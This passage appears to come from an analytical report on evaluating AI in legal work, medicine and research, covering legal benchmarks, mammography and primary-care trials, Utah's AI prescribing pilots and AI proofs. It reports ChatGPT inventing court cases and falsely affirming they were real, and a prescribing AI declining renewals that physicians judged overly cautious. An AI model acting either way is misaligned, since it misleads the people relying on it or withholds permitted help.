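In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a judge fined two lawyers over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were.

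Many others have since made the same mistake. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, submitted in May 2025) mentions more than 120 documented cases of invented citations and law. By July 2026, its co-author Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, put the number at over 1,700, according to Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026). Ho's figure also covers invented facts, so the two counts may not be comparable. Both include only inventions that somebody noticed.

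Fake citations keep reaching courts even though they are the easiest error to check. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and an AI system invents one citation in a hundred. About 26 percent of such briefs will contain at least one fake. If a brief contains one fake, a lawyer who looks up five citations will find it only one time in six, so she has to look up all 30, which takes half an hour. If she skips the check, she saves that half hour every time, and nothing goes wrong in about three briefs out of four. She will come to think that checking is a waste of time, until an opponent looks up a fake case in one of her briefs.

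People without a lawyer may also find it harder to check citations. Guha and colleagues point out that a few legal search companies control comprehensive access to American case law and statutes. A court's filing system could look up every citation automatically, which would be more reliable than expecting each filer to do it.

### From a real citation to a complete answer

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested 13 models on 413 legal research questions written by practising attorneys. It checked whether the models left out relevant law and whether they cited real sources that didn't support their claims. Each model could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer passed only if all its sources checked out and it met every item on a rubric, which had nine items on average.

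The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9 percent of the questions, although it earned 85.4 percent of the rubric points. Without search tools, it passed only 8.7 percent. All the models came out between February and June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Bad sources caused a minority of the failures. Across all the models, 4.3 percent of answers met the whole rubric but included a link that was broken or didn't lead to the claimed authority. That is about one in seven of the answers that met the rubric, though software could catch many of these bad links before a lawyer saw them. Omissions were a bigger problem. On 29.5 percent of questions, models missed at least one of the most heavily weighted items, such as the central legal conclusion.

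Models also did worse when they had to reconcile several authorities, some of them in conflict. They passed 20.4 percent of these questions and 29.9 percent of the others. Reconciling authorities is closer to legal judgment than looking up a rule. But the attorneys had kept only questions whose answer they could agree on, so these questions weren't much harder to grade. Weighing authorities seems difficult for models even when a grader knows the right answer.

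The scores may be somewhat too low, because an AI judge graded every answer and a single mistaken rejection fails the whole answer. In a trial on 341 rubric items from only 45 answers, the judge, GPT-5.4, rejected about a tenth of the items that most of the attorneys accepted. Its verdicts on whole answers still matched the attorneys' 86.7 percent of the time, so its errors evidently weren't independent. If they had been, a perfect answer to a nine-item question would have passed only 37 percent of the time.

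### Document review

Before a trial, each side may have to search huge numbers of emails and other electronic files for those relevant to the dispute, which lawyers call e-discovery. Missing one relevant document rarely matters as much as citing an invented case, so a lawyer can check the search by reviewing a sample of the documents.

Suppose software sorts a million documents and sets aside 900,000 as irrelevant. A lawyer reads 3,000 of those at random and finds nothing relevant. By the rule for error-free samples given earlier, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand of the documents set aside, or 900, are relevant. At a minute per document, reading the sample takes 50 hours, while reading all 900,000 would take 15,000.

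A case may depend on a single email, and the lawyer can't tell from the sample whether the 900 missed documents are only duplicates and trivial messages or include a confession. Human reviewers also miss documents, so the fair standard is their error rate rather than perfection.

Guha and colleagues call e-discovery a notable exception to the lack of public tests for practical legal work. One reason is that once reviewers have labeled a set of documents, anyone can measure how many of the relevant ones a system finds.

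### Contracts and other documents

A grader can check a contract for required terms but can't easily tell whether it is a good contract. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, built its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) around requirements that can be checked. In one public task, an AI agent receives the contracts of a company that is for sale and must write a report on any clauses that a change of owner would trigger. AI judges mark the report against a list of criteria, and the report passes only if it meets all of them.

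In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate on Harvey's 120 private tasks, at 27.1 percent, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). It met 96.3 percent of the individual criteria, but as in the earlier example with 20 criteria, passing a task requires meeting all of them. A report that misses one criterion may need only a small correction, but a lawyer has to find the problem before she can correct it.

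Faults in the grading can also keep scores down, and can look like failures by the models until someone examines the test. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. If each belonged to a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks had been impossible to pass. Vals AI found that the judges couldn't see tracked changes in submitted documents, which made it hard to grade edits to a contract.

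Artificial Analysis, another testing company, runs a separate version of the benchmark, *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1*, which fails any document containing a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
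| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria but also made more misleading statements than any other model, dozens of times as many as Astra for Law. A buyer who looked only at the criteria would have chosen the model whose work most needed checking. As with the medical rubrics described earlier, a list of things to include is a poor way to find mistakes. Comparing the work with the source documents revealed them because the documents contained the facts needed to check the statements. That method can't show whether a clause gives the client enough protection, which the client may learn only from a dispute years later.

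### Advice and advocacy

The most striking evidence that AI can do legal work that requires judgment comes from a test of short answers to students' questions. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 American law schools, all of whom taught from the same textbook. The professors wrote questions that students might ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Half required recalling a case, a statute or a legal doctrine, and the rest required applying the law to new facts or judging whether a rule was good policy.

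Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions at a similar length. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between two AI answers. When they compared an AI answer with a professor's, they chose the AI answer about 75 percent of the time.

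All 16 professors preferred the AI answers overall, and the advantage was nearly as large on questions with new facts as on recall questions. Longer answers won more often, but length and other measurable features of the writing explained only part of the AI's lead. The professors also agreed with each other more than their shared preference for AI would explain, so they seem to have shared a standard of quality, even on questions with no single right answer.

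The professors' preference for an answer, like the physicians' preference for a model's answers, doesn't establish that the answer is correct. The professors had to choose a winner even when they thought both answers were poor, and they were judging what would help a student. They knew contract law and would probably have noticed an obvious mistake, but they could still have preferred a well-explained answer with a subtle error to a correct answer that was too brief. The researchers could have marked the recall questions right or wrong, but they asked for a preference on those too.

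The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to learning. They flagged 3.5 percent of AI answers and 12.1 percent of their colleagues' answers. The flags are better evidence against serious errors in the AI answers than the preferences are, but flagging was optional, and an answer can harm learning because it's confusing rather than wrong.

The researchers also asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. The result therefore shows that AI is better than most of these professors at giving a brief reply after class. A lawyer who advises on settling a lawsuit, by contrast, can ask the client questions, read the file and spend a day on the problem.

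In another study, an AI grader missed fatal errors even though it had the right answers. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal writing, describes three judgments that AI models wrote for a Polish professional exam. An AI grader with the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three judgments are a tiny sample, but they show that incompetent work can get a high rubric score.

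Human graders of legal writing are inconsistent too. When 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 German practice exams without a points scheme, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale. German law also forbids examiners from marking a well-argued, defensible solution as wrong because it differs from the model answer. An AI judge may struggle to follow that rule. In a Thai study that Nagl describes, three examiners disagreed about answers that the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority view, though it was defensible and advocates are sometimes paid to argue such views.

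Lawyers may find it easier to compare two pieces of work than to score each one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys scored some of the results against rubrics and compared others in pairs. Averaged over the tasks, the ranking from the pairs had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the ranking from the rubrics. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the scoring.

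Individual comparisons were much less reliable. The attorneys chose the version meant to be better only 67 percent of the time, so the accurate ranking came from combining many judgments. The researchers also created the quality differences themselves by changing the model's instructions, and real memos may differ in less obvious ways. Still, the experiment suggests that some legal work is hard to grade because experts can't write down what they are looking for, even though they can recognise it. A developer could train a model on such comparisons, as long as attorneys don't share a bias, such as a preference for a confident tone.

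*PRBench*, the Professional Reasoning Benchmark (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), uses rubrics to grade open-ended advice. Legal experts wrote 500 questions based on their own work or on what clients ask, and 10 to 30 grading criteria for each question. Each criterion is worth from −10 to +10 points, so a model loses points for harmful advice. The best score on the full legal set was about 50 percent in November 2025. Muse Spark 1.3 now has the best score, 61.2 percent, on the current table from Scale AI, which runs the benchmark.

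But GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models overall, scores 43.1 percent, while the much older GPT-5 scores 49.0. The newer model may give worse legal advice, or it may give shorter answers that mention fewer of the listed points. The benchmark's AI judge agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

Court decisions are as noisy a measure of advocacy as verdicts are of settlement advice. Yang and his co-authors point out that a lawyer can write a strong brief and still lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic. Many of the clearer disputes also settle before a court decides them, as described earlier.

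### Why public measurement is thin

Guha and colleagues argue that the public knows too little about how well legal AI works. They give several reasons why legal work is harder to evaluate than work in other fields. Much of it is writing, which expensive experts have to grade by hand. The right answer to a question about eviction may depend on the county and the year, whereas the right reading of a chest X-ray for pneumonia doesn't depend on where the patient lives. Lawyers also have less of a tradition of measuring outcomes than doctors, and tend to measure effort, such as hours worked.

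Evaluation is also harder because the institutions that could do it often lack the incentive or the means. AI companies have the money and technical skill to test their products, but they gain from choosing easy tests. Paxton AI, for example, advertised over 94 percent accuracy on a benchmark that asked whether one court decision had explicitly overruled another. Programs that only count words do almost perfectly on that task. Law firms know how lawyers use AI, but a firm that discovers a good tool has little reason to tell its competitors. Academics are more independent but often lack money and access to the products, and government bodies lack technical expertise.

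A dispute over a Thomson Reuters research tool shows why the details of a test matter. The academic study that Yuvaraj cites found that the tool had an error rate of 33 percent. The company replied that its own tests had found a rate of about 10 percent. The researchers had published their questions but the company hadn't, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company's questions were easier, its definition of an error was narrower or the academics had chosen unusually hard cases.

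Companies can also withdraw from a test after seeing the results. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* describes an early 2025 study in which Vals AI compared several legal AI products with a control group of lawyers. LexisNexis withdrew from every task except legal research after the report was written, according to the legal website Xira.

Newer benchmarks address some of this criticism. *There is no free benchmark* says that no public test existed for research questions or contract editing, but Legal Research Bench and Harvey's LAB now cover much of that work. Most of their questions are private, however, to stop developers from training on them, and Harvey sells the kind of product its benchmark measures. Most of the scores are for general-purpose models rather than the tools law firms buy. Progress is also hard to track. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported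 a top pass rate of 14.2 percent on LAB in July, but it has since changed the test, so that figure isn't comparable with the 20.8 percent in November.

### Which stages has AI automated?

Test scores can't show how much legal work AI has taken over, and there is little direct evidence. Guha and colleagues found only a handful of studies on how legal professionals use AI and how it affects their speed and accuracy. Nagl describes an experiment in which help from GPT-4 raised law students' results on multiple-choice questions by 29 percentile points but didn't improve their essays. This fits the idea that AI helps most with work that is easy to check, but GPT-4 is several generations old, and the students may have found it easier to copy a multiple-choice answer than to improve an argument.

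The products on sale roughly indicate where companies expect AI to be useful. Guha and colleagues list tools for contract analysis, legal research, litigation, compliance monitoring, e-discovery and workflow management. Many of these involve searching and sorting documents, work that a lawyer can at least partly check. But a list of products doesn't show that lawyers have stopped doing the work themselves.

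Models' scores on legal tasks don't closely track how easy the tasks are to check. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that Vals AI and the investment firm NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first contact for people with legal problems. The models met 78 to 87 percent of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30 to 50 percent for naming a suitable local service, such as a legal aid office. Anyone can check a referral by phoning the office, whereas judging an explanation takes legal knowledge. The models probably did worse on referrals because local information is scattered and changes often, which has little to do with how hard the answers are to grade.

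Different standards of success also make it risky to compare scores, as with the three benchmarks of professional work. AI might have looked much worse at explaining contract law if the Stanford study had required answers to meet every item on a list, as LAB does for reports.

Even a model that did all of this well might not make legal services cheap. Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in February 2026 that the rules on who may practise law and the adversarial nature of legal disputes would keep costs high. These rules generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice, so a company may have to sell its AI to a lawyer, who charges for her time and responsibility, instead of selling advice directly to the client.

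When AI saves lawyers time in a dispute, they can use it up by filing more motions, which are formal requests to the court. Suppose a motion takes one side ten hours to write and the other side ten hours to answer. If AI halves both times, the motion takes ten hours in total instead of twenty. But if lawyers respond by filing three motions instead of one, the total rises to thirty hours. Filing more may be sensible for each side, because a lawyer who files less than her opponent could lose. This applies less to wills, leases and other work without an opponent, where faster drafting could lower the price.

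A perfect grader wouldn't remove either obstacle. Practice rules are somewhat related to grading, though. Clients often can't judge legal advice, so the state licenses the people who give it. Better public tests could strengthen the case for letting some AI systems advise clients directly, starting with routine questions on which lawyers agree. Better tests wouldn't reduce the incentive to file more motions, since both sides could use the better system.

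Many law firms bill by the hour and record what each hour was for, so their records could help show which stages of legal work AI has automated. If document review took fewer hours per case while advice took as many as before, that would support the idea that AI automates work sooner when it is easier to check. But firms have a reason to keep what they learn private, because knowing where AI saves time gives them an advantage over competitors.

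## Evidence from medicine

Doctors often disagree about a single patient, as the HealthBench grades showed, but they can settle some disputes that lawyers can't. A biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer. A clinic can phone patients two weeks later and ask whether they have recovered. Researchers can give a new kind of care to a random half of patients and compare the two halves' results, called *clinical endpoints*. The comparison shows, at least on average, what would have happened without the new care.

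Checking a radiologist's work is expensive, and some errors are found much sooner than others. When a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, sees something suspicious on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), a biopsy can soon show whether she was right. When she sees nothing, nobody takes a biopsy, and any cancer she missed is found only when it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. Checking the "all clear" results therefore means following thousands of apparently healthy women for years.

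### Reading mammograms

A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system decided whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

The most important measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The last three rows of this table come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

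| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI method if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20 percent higher than the standard rate. The measured rate was 12 percent lower, with a margin of error from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. So the AI method passed, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

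The extra cancers found at screening are also harder to interpret than they look. By the published rates, screening with AI found about 74 more cancers than standard screening but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have done any harm. The position paper takes the optimistic view, because most of the extra cancers were invasive but small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Interval cancers are themselves a proxy outcome, so researchers would have to follow the women for much longer to find out whether detecting the extra cancers early saves lives.

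Even this proxy took a large, long trial to measure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The AI group's detection rate was a fifth higher, but chance could still plausibly explain the difference (*p* = 0.052). The results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the first women joined the trial, a delay far too long for training a model.

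AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so this method could not have reduced the workload by more than half. A larger reduction would require letting AI read some mammograms alone, which the MASAI trial didn't test.

Radiologists don't seem to be running out of work. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a shortage of experienced breast radiologists that makes it hard for several countries to keep using two readers for each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's screening programme, also reports a shortage of radiologists. According to the study, the workload will probably grow because recent guidelines recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies as well.

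A rough calculation suggests that screening a wider range of ages could absorb nearly all of the saving. Suppose a programme screens women aged 50 to 69, with equal numbers at each age. Extending it to ages 40 to 74 would add 75 percent more mammograms. If each took 44 percent less reading, the total reading would be 1.75 × 0.56 = 0.98 of what it was before, so the programme would need about as many radiologists. Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, suggests in comments carried by AJMC that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and shorten waiting times. These sources describe shortages but don't measure employment or pay, so they can't show how much AI has changed demand for radiologists.

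### A sepsis alarm that learned from the treatment

Testing a medical AI system on old patient records is much cheaper than running a trial, but the results can be badly misleading. Epic, which sells health-records software, offered hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor recount in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

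One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Suppose 100 patients in a set of old records had sepsis, and doctors had put 70 of them on antibiotics. A tool that flagged everyone on antibiotics would find 70 of the 100 cases in the records, but on a ward it would flag those patients only after a doctor had started treating them.

The same kind of leakage can spoil tests of forecasting on past events. The old records may have been perfectly accurate about who had sepsis, but the internal test didn't measure whether the tool could recognise sepsis before anyone had acted on it. A stricter test would have hidden from the tool everything that happened after a doctor first suspected an infection.

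### Diagnosis by conversation

Diagnosis is harder to grade than image reading, because a doctor has to find out what is wrong by asking questions. Researchers can make it checkable by inventing the patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. They had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as going to an emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked.

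When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models identified them less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than people without the models. A written scenario includes all the important facts, whereas a person may leave some out or ignore a correct suggestion from the model.

Weak grading can't explain this failure, because the scenarios had reference answers that anyone could use to score the results. The usual test had left out the user. All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants also weren't ill, so they may have tried less hard than real patients would. But the gap is so large that a model's score on written cases is poor evidence of how well it would help someone at home.

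### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Primary care involves real patients with widely varying conditions, so researchers have to either ask doctors to judge the care or wait to see who recovers. Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, used both methods and got different results.

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. A tool called AI Consult runs in the background while they type their notes. It uses GPT-4o to look for mistakes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red warning but can ignore its advice.

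In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compares 39,849 visits to the two groups. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a follow-up trial that enrolled 9,691 patients.

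| Measure | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, first study | Physicians reading the visit records | 16% fewer with AI |
| Treatment errors, first study | The same physicians | 13% fewer with AI |
| Not feeling better after eight days, first study | Patients, by phone | 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without (not significant) |
| Appropriate treatment plan, follow-up trial | Kenyan family doctors | Odds 71% higher with AI |
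| Treatment failure within 14 days, follow-up trial | Family doctors, using follow-up calls and event reports | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without (not significant) |

The experts saw a clear improvement, but neither study detected one in patients' health. One reason is that most people with a cough or a fever recover even if the clinician makes a mistake, so an error that an expert can see often doesn't affect the outcome. The first study's figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57 percent of visits without AI, yet only 4.3 percent of the patients reached by phone said they weren't feeling better.

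The experts' grades have weaknesses too. When two physicians graded the same visit in the first study, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Much of that disagreement should average out over thousands of visits. The physicians also saw only the written record, and because AI Consult comments on the notes, some of the improvement could be better notes rather than better care.

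Korom and colleagues also had language models grade the visits. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another, but its grades showed a 22 percent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 percent in the physicians' grades. GPT-4.1 may have made fewer random grading mistakes, which hide real differences. Or it may have been biased towards care that followed another OpenAI model's advice. The study can't separate these explanations.

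In the follow-up trial, treatment failures were slightly more common with AI (102 patients) than without it (94). But the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent, with a margin of error from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. This result is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or no benefit.

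The trial was designed to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2 to 1 percent. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A study of that size could detect a drop from 2 to about 1.75 percent, based on the sample-size formula given earlier and the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician. Running the AI costs about four cents per patient, so the study would cost far more than the AI advice it evaluated.

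A 14-day endpoint also misses some of the most valuable advice. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. Without the prompt she would have sent him home, where his cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and the visit would have counted as a success.

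Researchers can evaluate care by counting specific decisions, a compromise between collecting opinions and waiting for rare outcomes. In the follow-up trial, Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that AI altered the correct use of antibiotics or the diagnosis of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. They did find that antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the AI cost to run.

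Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. In 1,000 cases with a red warning, the experts rated 92 percent of the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5 percent of cases, and the experts thought that 72 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. In the first study, treatment errors fell by a statistically insignificant 4 percent in the opening month. The 13 percent reduction came after Penda had made the tool faster and coached its staff to use it, and better graders would not have done either of those things.

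### Letting AI prescribe

Utah is testing whether AI can make some medical decisions without a clinician. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies with new AI products. In January 2026 it agreed to do so for Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions.

The system can renew 191 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes the original safeguards. Physicians would review the system's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, and the system would refer complex cases to a clinician.

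Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the program's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician disagreed, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two agreed with the AI 97 percent of the time. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases, and the physicians called 31 percent of those decisions overly cautious.

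The 97 percent figure is biased in the system's favor because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved cases and questioned 9 percent of them, both physicians would have approved only 83 percent of the renewals. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

A more serious problem is that the physicians judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer wouldn't know about it. The American College of Physicians points out in a letter that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication from the drug. It argues that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the system is safe to use independently. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence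 Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record, where both the AI and the reviewer could find what the patient didn't mention.

The planned samples are also small for detecting rare harm. By the rule for error-free samples, finding no serious errors in 250 patients would show only that the rate was below about 1.2 percent. With 1,250 patients, the limit would be 0.24 percent, or about one in 400. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident and the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, according to the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

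Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal. The state's medical licensing board had learned of the pilot only after it started, and in April had called for its immediate suspension. The state continued the pilot and set up a joint working group with the board.

Utah has since approved more ambitious pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one from Nolla Health, whose system can write first prescriptions for acne creams. It uses photographs of the face and a set of clinical questions to choose from pre-approved treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe pills. A physician must approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will prescribe by itself and a physician will review its decisions daily. After that, physicians will check a sample each week. Stevens's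 *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that the new pilots also have outside evaluators.

Acne is a sensible place to start using AI to prescribe, because a patient can see within weeks whether a cream is working and the wrong one rarely does lasting harm. Success with acne would not show that AI can safely prescribe heart drugs.

### Evidence and autonomy

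The strength of the evidence does not determine how much autonomy medical AI is given. The AI in the MASAI trial has the strongest evidence, yet plans for autonomy are furthest along where the published evidence is weakest.

| Use of AI | Main evidence | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography in MASAI | Randomised trial of 105,934 women with two years of follow-up | At least one radiologist reads every mammogram |
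| Advice at Penda | Randomised trial of 9,691 patients with no clear change in outcomes | The clinical officer makes every decision |
| Renewals by Doctronic | Agreement with the company's own physicians | Physicians approve every renewal in the first phase |
| Acne treatment by Nolla | The company's report that clinicians agree with over 96% of its recommendations | Physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, then review them afterwards |

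Lower stakes explain part of this pattern, since a poor choice of acne cream does much less harm than a missed cancer. A legal waiver explains more of it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal rules, so it's unclear whether Nolla's system needs the FDA's permission as a medical device.

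Other sources name safety and accountability as the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, because developers can't anticipate every condition in which a complex model will operate. They add that regulators such as the FDA often enforce this caution. ACP objects to renewals that no physician reviews or takes responsibility for at the time. Liability for mistakes is a related question. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that clinicians who rely on AI for long enough could lose some of their skill, which would make them worse at catching its errors.

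Difficulty of evaluation is part of the safety problem, because detecting rare harms takes very large samples. But it doesn't determine which uses go ahead. Mateen is working to bring AI Consult to other countries without proof that it improves patients' health, while radiologists still read every mammogram in a system that has passed a large trial.

Caution is justified even in mammography, because MASAI tested AI together with radiologists, who may have caught some of its mistakes. The trial's results therefore can't show how many cancers the AI would miss alone. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning the mammograms that the AI rates lowest-risk to be read by one radiologist or none. Those mammograms would contain very few cancers, so this new trial would need even more women than MASAI, and researchers would again have to wait two years to count the interval cancers.

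## Evidence from research

Research tasks vary widely in how hard they are to evaluate. A computer can check a mathematical proof in hours, while a medical trial can take years to show whether an AI system works. A laboratory experiment usually gives an answer eventually, but no comparable test shows whether a research question was worth asking. If difficulty of evaluation were the main obstacle to automation, AI should be strongest in mathematics, weaker in laboratory work and weakest at deciding what to study. The evidence mostly fits this order, although some of AI's failures in research have other causes.

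### Mathematics

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents had proved in 88 hours that a smooth outside force can make the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, break down, with some quantity in the solution becoming infinite within a finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how the proof was checked. Writing it in the formal language of Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, and checking it took another 17 hours, but mathematicians were still reading the 166-page report weeks later.

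Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as entered. A person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intend, but this is usually much less work than following the whole proof.

A month earlier, an Anthropic model had made progress on the then-unproven Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least about 42 percent do, and the model raised that bound to more than 66 percent. An employee with no mathematical training gave the model the problem, and it generated more than 600 initial ideas. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, reviewers looked for specific gaps, and Lean checked the proof. Another proof, by a different method, later gave the same figures.

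Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can't determine whether a theorem is new or interesting. Gusev and Bernal Neira faced this problem when they set groups of ordinary coding agents to work on five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. They described each area briefly and supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written more notes, draft papers and formal proofs than the two researchers could review in several months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they don't know how much of the rest is correct or new. They also cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who argues that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding proofs to checking them, explaining them and getting other mathematicians to accept them.

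### Protein design

Laboratory experiments take longer than checking a proof in Lean, but they can also settle whether an idea works. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed proteins that bind, or stick, to chosen targets. Many drugs work by binding to a protein in the body. The figures below come from *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

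| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies, which are very small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The first task was the hardest because the model, GPT-6.2, had to invent a shape rather than adapt a protein that already bound. Specialised biology models helped by turning its shapes into sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and choosing which candidates to test. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of 19 percent in its original paper, but that was a separate experiment, so the comparison is only rough.

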